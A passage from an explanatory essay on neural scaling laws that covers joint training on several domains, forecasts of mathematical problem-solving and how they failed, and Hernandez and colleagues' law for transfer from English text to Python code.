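Henighan and colleagues could not derive the logarithmic trend for captioned images, but they derived a similar one for two adjacent stretches of text. The loss on a token falls as a power law with its position, from the loss of a model that uses only token frequencies towards a limit L(N) that depends on model size N. Adding up how much the first stretch lowers the loss on the second gives a mutual information proportional to the starting loss minus L(N). L(N) is a power law with a small exponent α, so N^−α is close to 1 − α log N. The logarithm is therefore an approximation to a slow power law over a limited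 range. Over a wide enough range the gains would shrink further, since L(N) cannot fall below zero.

### Training on several domains together

The 2020 experiments did not compare joint training on images and text with separate training, so they did not show whether learning text helps or hurts a model's learning of images. Domains may compete for a network's limited capacity, or knowledge from one may help with another.

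Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, tried to put both effects into one formula. They ran more than 250 experiments, first fitting a separate law to each of seven kinds of data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor, and the other terms are the costs of limited model size and limited data.

| Data | Exponent for model size (α) | Exponent for data (β) |
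|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Molecules, written as strings | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Speech with text | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Speech | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Text | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Images | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Images with captions | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The same form holds throughout, but the exponents differ by a factor of three. The image exponent for model size matches the 0.13 that Henighan and colleagues found for 64×64 images in the coarser VQ encoding, although the two teams used different images and encoders.

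Aghajanyan and colleagues modeled the loss from training jointly on equal amounts of data from two domains. They averaged the losses from training on each domain separately, subtracted a constant for the most that the domains can help each other, and added two terms for competition, which shrink as the model and dataset grow. Joint training does worse than two separate models with the same amount of data per domain until it reaches a scale they call the competition barrier, and better beyond it.

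For speech and text, the formula predicted that crossing the barrier would take at least about 90 PF-days of compute, with 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. A 30-billion-parameter model later trained on about 50 billion tokens did cross it. Because the prediction came first, this is good evidence for the formula, but it is only one test of one pair, and speech and text have an unusual amount in common.

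Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models from scratch on images and text together. The loss fell with compute as C^−0.049, almost exactly the GPT-3 rate. The exponent was 0.061 for captions, 0.046 for documents that mix pictures and text, and 0.042 for plain text. The overall exponent stayed between 0.046 and 0.049 across four training mixtures. The fits also predicted the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model, larger than any used for fitting, with an average error of about 0.6%.

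These models take in pictures but produce only text, which makes the match with GPT-3 less surprising. The match shows that adding pictures to the input does little to change how text prediction scales, but not that predicting pictures scales like predicting text.

Shukor and colleagues also compared training from scratch with starting from a language model already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. On captions, the model trained from scratch caught up within 100 billion tokens. On plain text and mixed documents, they estimated it might need up to a trillion. Starting from a language model therefore saves a lot of training but does not seem to give a lasting advantage.

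Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested joint training more directly in *Beyond Language Modeling*. They trained models from scratch to predict text token by token and to generate images by diffusion. One model learned from 520 billion text tokens, and others from the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data. Adding video did not harm prediction of ordinary web text, and may have helped slightly. Adding captioned images made it somewhat worse, which they attribute mainly to captions being worded differently from web text. Text consistently improved image generation.

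By default, the network has separate weights for text and images in part of each layer. When text and images shared all the weights, the model did worse on both. The best balance between model size and data also differs between vision and language. As compute (C) grows, the ideal amount of data rises as C^0.63 for vision and C^0.53 for language. With the ideal amount of each, the ratio of visual data to text would be 51 times higher at a trillion parameters than at a billion. A mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only a few of the network's many sub-networks, narrowed this difference between vision and language.

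Two other papers from 2026 also find that the domains need different treatment. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* reports different allocation trends for the language and multimodal objectives. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, the best mixture was 70% language, 25% image understanding and 5% image generation.

The number of examples that pair the two domains also matters. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, fixed the total data and varied how much of it came in pairs. In one task, a network received a written digit as an image and a spoken digit as audio, and had to give the last digit of their sum. Neither input alone helps predict the answer. Unpaired examples never improved performance on this task, and with paired examples the loss began to fall only after the network had seen about 2,900 different pairs and had trained on pairs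 about 40,000 times in all, counting repeats. These were small classification experiments, but they show that learning a relation between two domains can require a minimum amount of paired data, even where the loss within each domain falls smoothly from the start.

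## Mathematics: generated problems and harder tests

A mathematics problem determines its answer, so a model that has learned the right procedure can give it with certainty, whereas text, images and video all leave some uncertainty about what comes next. Henighan and colleagues included mathematics because of this difference. Solving a problem means carrying out an algorithm, which seemed a different kind of task from guessing the next word or pixel, so testing mathematics would show how general the scaling laws were.

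### A generator of school problems

The problems came from a program that Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues released with *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (2019) to test neural networks. It generates plain-text questions on algebra, arithmetic, calculus, comparisons, measurement, whole numbers, polynomials and probability. Most of the questions follow a national school curriculum up to age 16, excluding geometry.

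In one sample question, the solver must solve −42r + 27c = −1167 and 130r + 4c = 372 for r, which is 4. Another defines x(g) = 9g + 1, q(c) = 2c + 1, f(i) = 3i − 39 and w(j) = q(x(j)), and the solver must find f(w(a)). This requires working out that w(a) is 18a + 3, keeping that result, and putting it into f to get 54a − 30. The program usually picks the answer first and works backwards to a question, because questions built at random tend to be trivial or impossibly hard. An answer counts as correct only if every character matches the expected answer.

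Saxton and colleagues chose mathematics because people solve problems in it more by learning and applying rules than by drawing on experience. The rules also carry over between topics. Addition works the same inside a multiplication or a polynomial as it does alone, so a network that has learned the rule should be able to solve problems unlike the ones it trained on. The researchers therefore included an interpolation test, with the same types of problem as in training, and an extrapolation test, with larger numbers, more numbers or longer chains of steps.

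A numerical setting in the program, called "entropy", controls the difficulty. It describes the variety of the questions, not uncertainty about the answers. At level s there are roughly 10^s possible problems. Henighan and colleagues drew training problems evenly from levels 3 to 10. The standard interpolation test uses level 8, and the extrapolation test uses level 12 along with some longer chains of steps. They also made their own test sets at levels 1 to 19.

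The models read the problems one character at a time, in 512-character sequences filled with one problem after another. Only the answer characters counted towards the loss. In the main experiments, the generator produced new problems throughout training, so the models could not run out of data.

### The fits and their weak points

The main fits describe the loss on the extrapolation problems, in nats per character of the answer, with compute in PF-days:

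L(N) = 0.28 + (N / 1.1 × 10^4)^−0.16

L(C) = 0.14 + (C / 1.4 × 10^−5)^−0.17

Increasing parameters tenfold removes 31% of the reducible loss, and increasing compute tenfold removes 32%. The compute exponent is more than three times that of language and close to the 0.16 for 16×16 images. At face value, mathematics is among the domains where reducible loss falls fastest with scale.

The smooth curve calls for caution, partly because Henighan and colleagues left two types of problem out of the main fits. Both ask for the probability of some result when drawing items without replacement, with more draws than in training. Larger models sometimes had a higher loss on these problems than smaller ones, although they got more of the answers right. This can happen when a model becomes very confident, because a confident mistake adds a lot to the loss. Henighan and colleagues explain that these two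 types would have dominated the trend. That is a fair reason to plot them separately, but these problems are also the clearest cases in the study where the loss failed to fall with size.

The loss on the training problems fitted a power law less well than the loss on the harder test. Memorisation is one likely cause. Level 3 has about a thousand problems and level 10 has ten billion, but each level made up an eighth of the training data. Even the shortest training run covered at least 690 million problems, so the easiest ones must have come up thousands of times each, while most of those at level 10 never appeared. A model could memorise the easy answers but would have to work out the hard ones. The standard interpolation test has the same weakness, because Henighan and colleagues did not remove its problems from the training data. The extrapolation problems are a cleaner test because they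 cannot have appeared in training.

The fitted laws for compute and model size also disagree. At 1 PF-day the compute law gives a loss of about 0.29, and the paper's rule for model size puts the best model for that budget at about 100 million parameters. The size law gives a model that large a loss of about 0.51, even if it is trained until it stops improving. For video and for 8×8 images, the two laws agree to within 0.05 nats. Henighan and colleagues warn that weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, may have affected the compute law for mathematics. Weight decay typically hurts performance early in training and helps later. Whatever the cause, the disagreement is a reason to trust the mathematics exponents less than those for images.

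### A constant that cannot be entropy

Henighan and colleagues interpret the fitted constant for images as the entropy of the data. They acknowledge that this interpretation fails for mathematics. The entropy of an answer given its question is zero, but the fits level off at 0.14 or 0.28 nats per character.

Those constants are large enough to matter. A loss of 0.14 corresponds to a typical probability of 87% for the correct character, and a loss of 0.28 to 76%. These probabilities multiply over a five-character answer, so even an unlimited model that followed these curves would give the right answer a probability of only about 50% at the lower loss and 25% at the higher.

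Part of the explanation is that the test problems are harder than the training problems. A model could fit its training data perfectly and still fail on larger numbers, so Henighan and colleagues expected some loss to remain on problems above level 10. The constant would then measure how poorly the learned method carries over to harder problems. It could also come from the optimiser, the architecture, or fitting three constants to a limited range of model sizes, and the fit alone is not enough to separate these causes. Mathematics is the only domain in the study with a known entropy, and there a curve of the usual form levels off at a different value. This doesn't refute the interpretation of the constant as entropy for images, where the test and training pictures came from the same source.

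### Harder problems than in training

Larger models did better on harder problems. At each difficulty level, the loss followed a fairly smooth power law plus a constant, though the exponent and the constant changed with the level. Performance got steadily worse beyond level 10, and the trend had a kink at that level. This suggests some overfitting to the training range.

Henighan and colleagues then compared models of different sizes at the same training loss, which the larger models reached sooner. The models performed almost identically on unseen problems at every difficulty level, both inside the training range and beyond it.

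Larger networks did better on hard problems only because they reached a lower training loss. At equal training loss, they showed no sign of generalising better than small ones. They would have done better on bigger numbers if they had been more likely to discover the general rule for, say, multiplication, while small networks relied on approximations that worked only on familiar numbers. Language models had behaved in a similar way on books and Wikipedia, and image models on ImageNet, but here the test problems were harder as well as different.

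Size still matters a great deal in practice, because a small model may never reach the training loss of a large one. But the finding removes one reason to expect a sudden change, in which a network becomes large enough to start reasoning and then handles problems of any difficulty. It fits better with a later remark by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah that reasoning may be a point on a smooth scale. However, the evidence covers only one family of synthetic problems, and the models had to answer immediately, without writing out intermediate steps.

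In a small experiment, Henighan and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of increasing size on 6 times 4 and compared the probabilities of different answers. The smallest models gave more probability to small numbers near those in the question. Somewhat larger ones gave extra weight to multiples of 4 and of 6, and the largest gave 24 a high probability. The loss on the correct answer fell smoothly through these stages, but a user who saw only each model's top answer would have seen only a change from wrong to right.

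### Two discouraging forecasts in 2021

Generated problems can be solved with routine procedures. In March 2021 a group at Berkeley and the University of Chicago turned to problems that need more ingenuity.

 

In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from US high-school competitions. They also gave 20 of the problems to six university students. A computer science PhD student who disliked mathematics got 40% right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

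After extra training on mathematics exercises, GPT-2 scored 5.4% with 0.1 billion parameters and 6.9% with 1.5 billion. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 5.2% when given eight solved examples and no such training. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that accuracy would keep rising by a fixed amount each time model size was multiplied by a given factor, and estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. They concluded that the field needed new algorithms.

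The estimate is easy to reproduce. From the smallest GPT-2 to the largest, accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points over a fifteenfold increase in size, or about 1.3 points for every tenfold increase. At that rate, gaining the remaining 33 points would take another 26 tenfold increases. The estimate therefore extrapolates over 26 orders of magnitude from four models that span little more than one. It also depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. If accuracy instead rises by a constant percentage of its current value with each tenfold increase, the same two scores give roughly 4 × 10^17 parameters, which is still impractical but more than 17 orders of magnitude smaller.

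Seven months later, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) made a similar forecast for much easier problems. Its dataset, GSM8K, has 8,500 primary-school word problems, each needing two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people, who get six each. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes and, extending the trend "naively", estimated that a model would need about 10^16 parameters to score 80%.

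They used the number to argue for a better method. They trained a second network, a verifier, to estimate whether a solution was correct, then had the first model write 100 solutions to each problem and kept the one the verifier rated highest. This raised performance about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. Generating more solutions helped up to about 400 per problem, after which the search increasingly found wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

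Writing out the steps lowered accuracy on MATH but raised it on GSM8K. On MATH, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 dropped from 6.9% to 5.3% when it wrote out its steps, probably because early mistakes led to errors in later steps. On GSM8K, a 6-billion-parameter model scored 20.6% with its steps and 5.2% when trained to give only the answer. Hendrycks and colleagues had expected written steps to start helping once models made fewer mistakes in them.

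Cobbe and colleagues also found that loss and accuracy did not always improve together, as Henighan and colleagues had with the probability problems. During fine-tuning, the share of problems a model solved at the first attempt kept rising long after its loss on test problems began to worsen. Using a scaling law for loss to decide when to stop would therefore have ended fine-tuning too early.

### How the forecasts failed

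The MATH forecast held for 15 months, until *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) presented Minerva in June 2022. Minerva was a version of PaLM, a family of Google language models, trained further on 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and scientific papers, together with some general text. It wrote out its working, and could also produce many solutions to a problem and give the most common answer.

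| Accuracy on MATH | 8 billion parameters | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 1.5% | 4.4% | 8.8% |
| Minerva, one solution | 14.1% | 27.6% | 33.6% |
| Minerva, majority vote | 25.4% | 43.4% | 50.3% |

The 62-billion-parameter model passed 40% with about 10^24 times fewer parameters than the forecast required. The table also shows that little of the improvement came from size alone. Increasing PaLM from 8 to 540 billion parameters added 7 points to its score. At 540 billion, the mathematical training added 25 points and voting added another 17. The smallest Minerva model, with a single solution per problem, scored higher than the largest PaLM.

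Model size still mattered. Between 8 and 62 billion parameters, Minerva's single-solution accuracy rose by about 16 points per tenfold increase in size, compared with 1.3 points in the GPT-2 data. Better training data had increased the benefit of size, which an extrapolation from the old data could not have shown.

On GSM8K, the largest Minerva model scored 78.5% with voting. *TinyGSM* (2023) reports 81.5% for a model used with a verifier. The model has 1.3 billion parameters, nearly 8 million times fewer than the forecast. GPT-3.5, a larger model, wrote the training problems and their Python solutions. Training on these raised the small model's score from 44.6% to 68.2%, and adding the verifier raised it to 81.5%. Because the training data came from a larger model, the result does not show that small models could have reached this score on their own.

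Hendrycks and colleagues were badly wrong about the number, but largely right that bigger versions of the same Transformers would not be enough. The gains came mostly from other changes, which arrived within two years and were much less exotic than the "conceptual and algorithmic breakthroughs" they had called for.

### From reasoning models to the Riemann hypothesis

The next large change was reasoning models, which learn to solve problems by reinforcement learning. The model writes long attempts at a problem, and training makes the kind of working that led to a correct answer more likely. Cobbe and colleagues had used the same signal, whether the final answer was correct, to train their verifiers. Reasoning models also use far more computation on each question.

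Competition problems soon became too easy to measure progress. FrontierMath, a newer benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, has extremely difficult problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a top score of 2.0% before OpenAI's reasoning model o3, 24% after it, and 40.7% for 2025 as a whole. By September 2026 the top score was 94%, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026.

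AI now also proves theorems that mathematicians could not. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, cited by Todd, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054.

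The 2020 law predicted very little of this directly. It relates the loss on generated problems to model size and training compute, with the data and the method held fixed. It has no term for better data, voting among answers, a verifier, or the computation a model uses on a question after training. Reinforcement learning also has a different objective, since it rewards correct answers, while the law concerns the prediction of text. The law's qualitative lesson, that a larger model does better within one method, did carry over. Todd counts pre-training as one of four drivers of recent progress, along with reinforcement learning, computation at the time of answering, and the software that lets models act as agents. Scale therefore contributed to these results, but a forecaster with only the 2020 curve could not have predicted when any of them would occur.

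### Predicting solved problems from compute

A more direct approach is to fit a scaling law to the share of problems a model solves. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues did this for GSM8K and MATH in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), which was presented at ICLR 2026. They tested checkpoints of Pythia, a family of openly available language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 problems from each dataset. The checkpoints spanned about five orders of magnitude in compute.

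Their measure is pass-at-k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over the problems. They fitted

−log(pass-at-k) = E₀ + C₀ / C^α

where C is pre-training compute and the three constants depend on k. This is the 2020 formula with the negative logarithm of the pass rate in place of the loss.

Both α and E₀ depend on the number of attempts. On GSM8K with one attempt, α is about 0.12 and E₀ about 2. With 10,000 attempts, α rises to about 0.38 and E₀ falls to zero. Ten times more compute then removes 58% of the reducible part, compared with 24% for a single attempt. Pass-at-k is a lenient measure, though, because it counts a problem as solved if just one of the 10,000 attempts succeeds, and a user would still need some way to find that attempt.

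The fitted value of E₀ for one attempt describes the curve of one model family over one range, with one way of sampling answers, and is not a limit on language models in general. Taken literally, it would cap the pass rate at e^−2, or about 14%, however much compute goes into training, but the 540-billion-parameter PaLM scored 56.5% on the full GSM8K test with no special training in mathematics.

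Schaeffer and colleagues tested forecasting by fitting the law to checkpoints trained with less compute and predicting the pass rate of the one trained with the most, a 12-billion-parameter model that used about 250 PF-days. With one attempt or 100, the forecast was reliable only if the fit included a checkpoint within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. The error then settled at about 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate, so at a pass rate near 5%, the forecast would be about a third too high or too low. With 10,000 attempts, the fit needed a checkpoint within about one and a half orders of magnitude. By comparison, the 2021 forecast for MATH extrapolated across 26 orders of magnitude in model size.

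Schaeffer and colleagues also tried predicting the pass rate from the probability a model gives to each problem's reference solution, a measure closer to the loss in the 2020 papers. On GSM8K, the constants of this law stayed stable even when the fit used only models with 100,000 times less compute than the target, but the forecasts were no more accurate overall. On MATH, the constants were stable over only a factor of about 100 in compute, and the researchers do not know why the two datasets differ.

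## Transfer from English text to Python code

The scaling laws for text, images, video and mathematics describe models trained on plenty of the kind of data they have to predict. Many useful tasks, such as judging which of two summaries a person would prefer, have far less data, so developers usually fine-tune a pre-trained model. Henighan and colleagues had seen pre-training help large image models more than small ones, but they had no unit for measuring the benefit.

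In February 2021 Hernandez and colleagues measured how much extra data for the target task would have the same effect as pre-training. They found that this amount follows a power law in both model size and the amount of fine-tuning data.

### Three sets of Python models

The team trained three sets of Transformers to predict Python code. The from-scratch models started from random values and trained only on Python. The text models trained first on English from web pages, Wikipedia and books, and then on Python. The mixed models trained first on half English and half code in other programming languages, mostly C, Java, JavaScript and C++, and then on Python.

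The Python data consisted of 22 billion characters from public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The team kept 3% of it for testing. They varied both model size and the amount of Python by four orders of magnitude, and continued every run until the loss on Python stopped improving.

Python is very different from English because it is a formal language for instructing a computer, but Python programs contain some English in their comments and function names. Hernandez and colleagues argued that many tasks of future interest would be about as far from the data available for pre-training as Python is from English.

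### Pre-training measured in characters of Python

The paper illustrates its measure with a model of 40 million parameters. A graph shows the loss on Python against the amount of Python, with one curve for training from scratch and a lower one for fine-tuning after English text. To find what the English was worth, start at the fine-tuned model that had 3 × 10^5 characters of Python, and move right at the same loss until you meet the from-scratch curve. The amount of Python at that point is the total effective data, D_E. The fine-tuned model really did see part of it, the fine-tuning dataset D_F. The rest is the effective data transferred:

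D_T = D_E − D_F

In this example D_T is about 3 × 10^8 characters, roughly 1,000 times D_F. A model of the same size trained from scratch would have needed about 300 million more characters of Python to do as well.

Measuring the benefit of pre-training as an amount of data is useful because data has a price, while few people can say what a loss reduction of a tenth of a nat is worth. But the measure depends on a comparison with models trained from scratch, so anything that makes those runs worse, such as poor training settings, makes pre-training look more valuable.

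### The transfer law

When Python was scarce, the results fitted

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

where N is the number of parameters without embeddings, and D_T and D_F are in characters. The constants depend on the pre-training data:

| Pre-training data | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 1.9 × 10^4 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half non-Python code | 2.1 × 10^5 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

For the 40-million-parameter model with 3 × 10^5 characters of Python, N^0.38 is about 774 and D_F^0.18 is about 9.7. Multiplying these by 1.9 × 10^4 gives a D_T of 1.4 × 10^8 characters, about 475 times the fine-tuning dataset. The paper's graph shows about 1,000 times for the same model. A single formula for all model and dataset sizes can easily be off by a factor of two at one point, so the law is useful for estimating orders of magnitude but not much more precise than that.

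The same arithmetic for larger fine-tuning datasets, still with 40 million parameters, gives the following values.

| Python for fine-tuning (characters) | D_T after text | Multiple of D_F | D_T after text and code | Multiple of D_F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^5 | 1.4 × 10^8 | 475 | 5.5 × 10^8 | 1,800 |
| 3 × 10^6 | 2.2 × 10^8 | 72 | 6.8 × 10^8 | 230 |
| 3 × 10^7 | 3.3 × 10^8 | 11 | 8.5 × 10^8 | 28 |

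D_T, the effective data transferred, changes little when the fine-tuning dataset grows a hundredfold. Pre-training acts roughly like adding a fixed amount of Python data, so it helps much more with a few hundred pages of code than with a large archive.

Code in other languages helped less than the team had expected. Based on the ratio of the two k values, its advantage over plain text is a factor of about 11 when there is almost no Python to fine-tune on, and shrinks as the amount of Python grows. The team concluded that data in the target language is much better than data in a neighbouring one. *Scaling Laws for Code* (late 2025) reports more than 1,000 training runs in which programming languages did help one another, particularly those with similar syntax. The gain for Python may have been modest partly because the syntax of C, Java and JavaScript is quite unlike Python's.

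Hernandez and colleagues treat the exponent α as a measure of how far the pre-training data is from the target, with smaller values for closer data. They suggest that the exponent β depends only on the architecture and the target, because it was 0.38 for both kinds of pre-training. This evidence is thin because the comparison includes only two kinds of pre-training data, one all English and the other half English, and the target never changes.

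The researchers also found the formula by trial and error. Plots of D_T alone gave noisy lines, so they plotted the transferred share of the effective data, D_T / (D_F + D_T), on an axis that stretches out values near 0 and 1. This gave a straight line for each dataset size, all with a slope of about 0.38. A second fit described how the lines shifted as the dataset grew. The result holds over four orders of magnitude in model size and three in dataset size.

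### Ten times the parameters for a hundred times the data

The best-known consequence of the law is an exchange rate. Ten times more parameters multiplies D_T by 10^0.38, or 2.4. To get the same increase from Python, D_F must grow by a factor of

10^(0.38/0.18) ≈ 130

which the paper rounds to 100, because β is about twice α. On these terms, a developer with a small dataset could collect a hundred times more code or use a model ten times larger, and end up in about the same place.

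D_T compares models of the same size, so a large and a small model with equal D_T have equal loss only if from-scratch models of those two sizes would do equally well on the same data. That is nearly true when data is very scarce, because larger from-scratch models then do no better than smaller ones.

The rate depends as much on how little extra Python raises D_T as on how much extra parameters raise it. A hundred times more Python raises D_T by a factor of only 2.3. For the mixed models, the same calculation equates a tenfold increase in size with about 9,000 times more Python. Size helps these models no more than it helps the text models, but their α is smaller, so additional Python raises D_T by an even smaller factor. The rate stops applying once D_F is no longer small relative to D_T, because the Python itself then makes up much of the effective data.

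Hernandez and colleagues suggest a cheap way to use this. Before paying for more data, a developer could fine-tune a model on 1% and 10% of the existing data, fine-tune smaller models on all of it, and compare how much each reduction hurts performance.

### A bend instead of a flat line

With a fixed amount of Python data, the loss of models trained from scratch fell as the number of parameters grew, up to a point, and then stayed flat. The loss of pre-trained models kept falling, but more slowly once data started to run short.

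The transfer law accounts for the difference. Kaplan and colleagues had described the loss as a function of size and data together, and Hernandez and colleagues put the effective data into that formula in place of the real data:

L ≈ [(N₀/N)^(a/b) + D₀/(k · D_F^α · N^β)]^b

As before, a and b are the exponents for size and data. For a model trained from scratch, the second term is D₀/D, which does not depend on N, so adding parameters stops lowering the loss once this term dominates. For a pre-trained model, the second term keeps falling as N grows, because larger models benefit more from pre-training. When this term dominates, the loss falls as N^(−bβ).

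With the language values of 0.076 for a and 0.095 for b, the exponent is 0.076 where data is ample and about 0.036 where it is short. Ten times more parameters would lower the loss by 16% in the first case and 8% in the second, while a model short of data and without pre-training would gain nothing. These percentages are only illustrative, because the right b for Python is unknown. The original formula fit the team's from-scratch Python runs poorly, though they thought more careful tuning might have improved the fit.

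Fine-tuning also used compute more efficiently than training from scratch if pre-training compute is excluded, which is reasonable for anyone who starts from an existing model. With 3 × 10^8 characters of Python, the fine-tuned models reached a lower loss for the same compute, and the gap widened with model size. With about 30 times more Python, the two methods had a similar best loss for a given amount of compute, though it was easier to get close to that loss by fine-tuning.

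### Ossification

All of this applies to what the paper calls the low-data regime. For each model size, the team estimated how much Python would bring the loss within about 1% of what unlimited Python would give. A fine-tuning dataset is in this regime if it is at most a tenth of that amount. The estimates were noisy, and the team made a judgement call to use a looser threshold of 5% for the fine-tuned models.

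The fit breaks down outside this regime, more severely for the mixed models than for the text models. One reason is that the loss curves nearly coincide when data is ample, so a tiny difference in loss becomes a large difference in measured effective data.

Pre-training can also hurt performance. Models with about a million parameters and more than 10^8 characters of Python did better when trained from scratch than after pre-training. Small pre-trained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as they should have needed. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification. They describe pre-training as a bad starting point from which the weights cannot fully recover. In such cases D_T is negative, which the transfer law cannot describe because k · D_F^α · N^β is always positive.

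*Scaling Laws for Transfer* did not test whether better settings would remove the effect, and suggested that large models might behave differently. Later work on code suggests that they do, or at least that the harm is not inevitable. Five months later, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) presented Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Codex is a family of OpenAI models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained on 159 gigabytes of Python. They were surprised to find that starting from a pre-trained GPT model gave no better result than starting from scratch, though training converged faster. The transfer law is consistent with this finding, if it can be extrapolated that far. For 12 billion parameters and 1.6 × 10^11 characters, it estimates that the English text is worth only about 8% of the Python dataset, a gain that would be easy to miss.

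*Code Llama* (2023) reports a clear benefit from pre-training in a still larger run. Its 7-billion-parameter model started from Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and trained on 500 billion more tokens, mostly code. An identical model trained from scratch on the same mix finished with the loss that the pre-trained model had reached about halfway through, 240 billion tokens earlier. But Llama 2 had already trained on 80 billion tokens of code among its 2 trillion, so the comparison did not test transfer from English alone.

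Later research found that pre-training can harm a model's performance after fine-tuning. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) pre-trained models on text in which many passages were repeated often, then fine-tuned them on Python. An 800-million-parameter model performed only as well as a model trained from scratch with 1.6 times fewer parameters. Models pre-trained on text without the repetition did better, so the harm came from the repetition and not from the English text itself.

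Pre-training for too long can also make fine-tuning less effective. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. A 7-billion-parameter model showed no such decline over the same range. In smaller experiments, longer pre-training made the models more sensitive to any change in their weights, including random noise. This fragility is nearly the opposite of the stiffness that the word ossification suggests, so the two effects may well be different.

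*Scaling Laws for Code* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested mixing English and code from the start of training. It used 117 training runs on pure code, then repeated the whole set with 30% and 70% English. The fitted curves show English helping small models that have little code, but by about a billion parameters, pure code was better at every ratio of data to model size. This agrees with the transfer paper's finding that English is less useful when code is plentiful. It seems to disagree on model size, since the transfer law predicts that larger models gain more from text. But every run used at least 2 billion tokens, so none tested the very small datasets for which the transfer law predicts the most benefit. English's advantage for the smallest models is also partly extrapolated, because the curves extend down to 32 million parameters and the smallest model trained had 200 million.

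### Stray Python in the English text

Web pages contain some code, so the text models might have learned Python directly from them. Without fine-tuning, the larger models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text dataset. If 0.3% of the text was Python, that would account for their performance without any transfer from English.

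To test whether stray Python in the pre-training text explained the effect, the team mixed in a known amount, 0.3%, rather than trying to count what was already there. If a similar amount of hidden Python had caused the original effect, the addition should have doubled the effective data. The effective data instead rose by a factor of 4.5, and the team concluded that most of the effect was real transfer from English.

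The conclusion holds up, but the experiment cannot show how much a model would learn about Python from text with no code in it. The added Python was evidently worth about 3.5 times its own size when combined with English. If stray Python in the original text got the same boost, it could have produced the whole effect while making up less than 0.09% of that text. Even then, the Python alone would explain less than a third of the effect, and the rest would have to come from the English.

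### The extrapolation to GPT-3

Hernandez and colleagues also used the law to guess why very large models can do new tasks with few examples or none. The formula wrongly gives a D_T of zero when there is no fine-tuning data, so they set D_F to one character. This makes the D_F term equal 1, leaving D_T = k · N^0.38. For a model the size of GPT-3, they got 3.7 × 10^8 characters after pre-training on text and 4.1 × 10^9 after pre-training on the mixture. By this estimate, a GPT-3 trained only on English text would predict Python as well as an equally large model trained on 370 million characters of Python.

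Increasing the fine-tuning data D_F from one character to 300, about the length of a few short examples, multiplies the effective data transferred from text by 2.8. On this basis, "Scaling Laws for Transfer" calls it unsurprising that GPT-3 scored 10 to 15 points higher on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, when its prompt included examples.

The analysis is speculative, as "Scaling Laws for Transfer" acknowledges. It extrapolates two orders of magnitude beyond the paper's largest model and five below its smallest dataset, and it treats examples in a prompt as if the model had trained on them. The choice of one character is also arbitrary, but using ten would raise the figure by only half.

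The Codex results suggest that this amount of effective data may be of little practical use. Chen and colleagues gave models 164 hand-written programming problems and ran the resulting programs to see if they worked. GPT models without the Python training, at sizes up to 12 billion parameters, solved almost none, while a Codex model with 300 million parameters solved 13.2%. These results are consistent with the extrapolation, which implies that text pretraining would be worth about 1.3 × 10^8 characters of Python to a 12-billion-parameter model, less than a thousandth of what Codex was trained on.

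### How much depends on the training recipe

The team took their training settings from earlier work on language models and did little to adapt them to code or fine-tuning. They tried a few other learning rates, but none improved the results. On the smallest datasets, training ended during warm-up, while the learning rate was still rising to its full value. Since D_T compares two sets of runs, bad settings could make it too high or too low.

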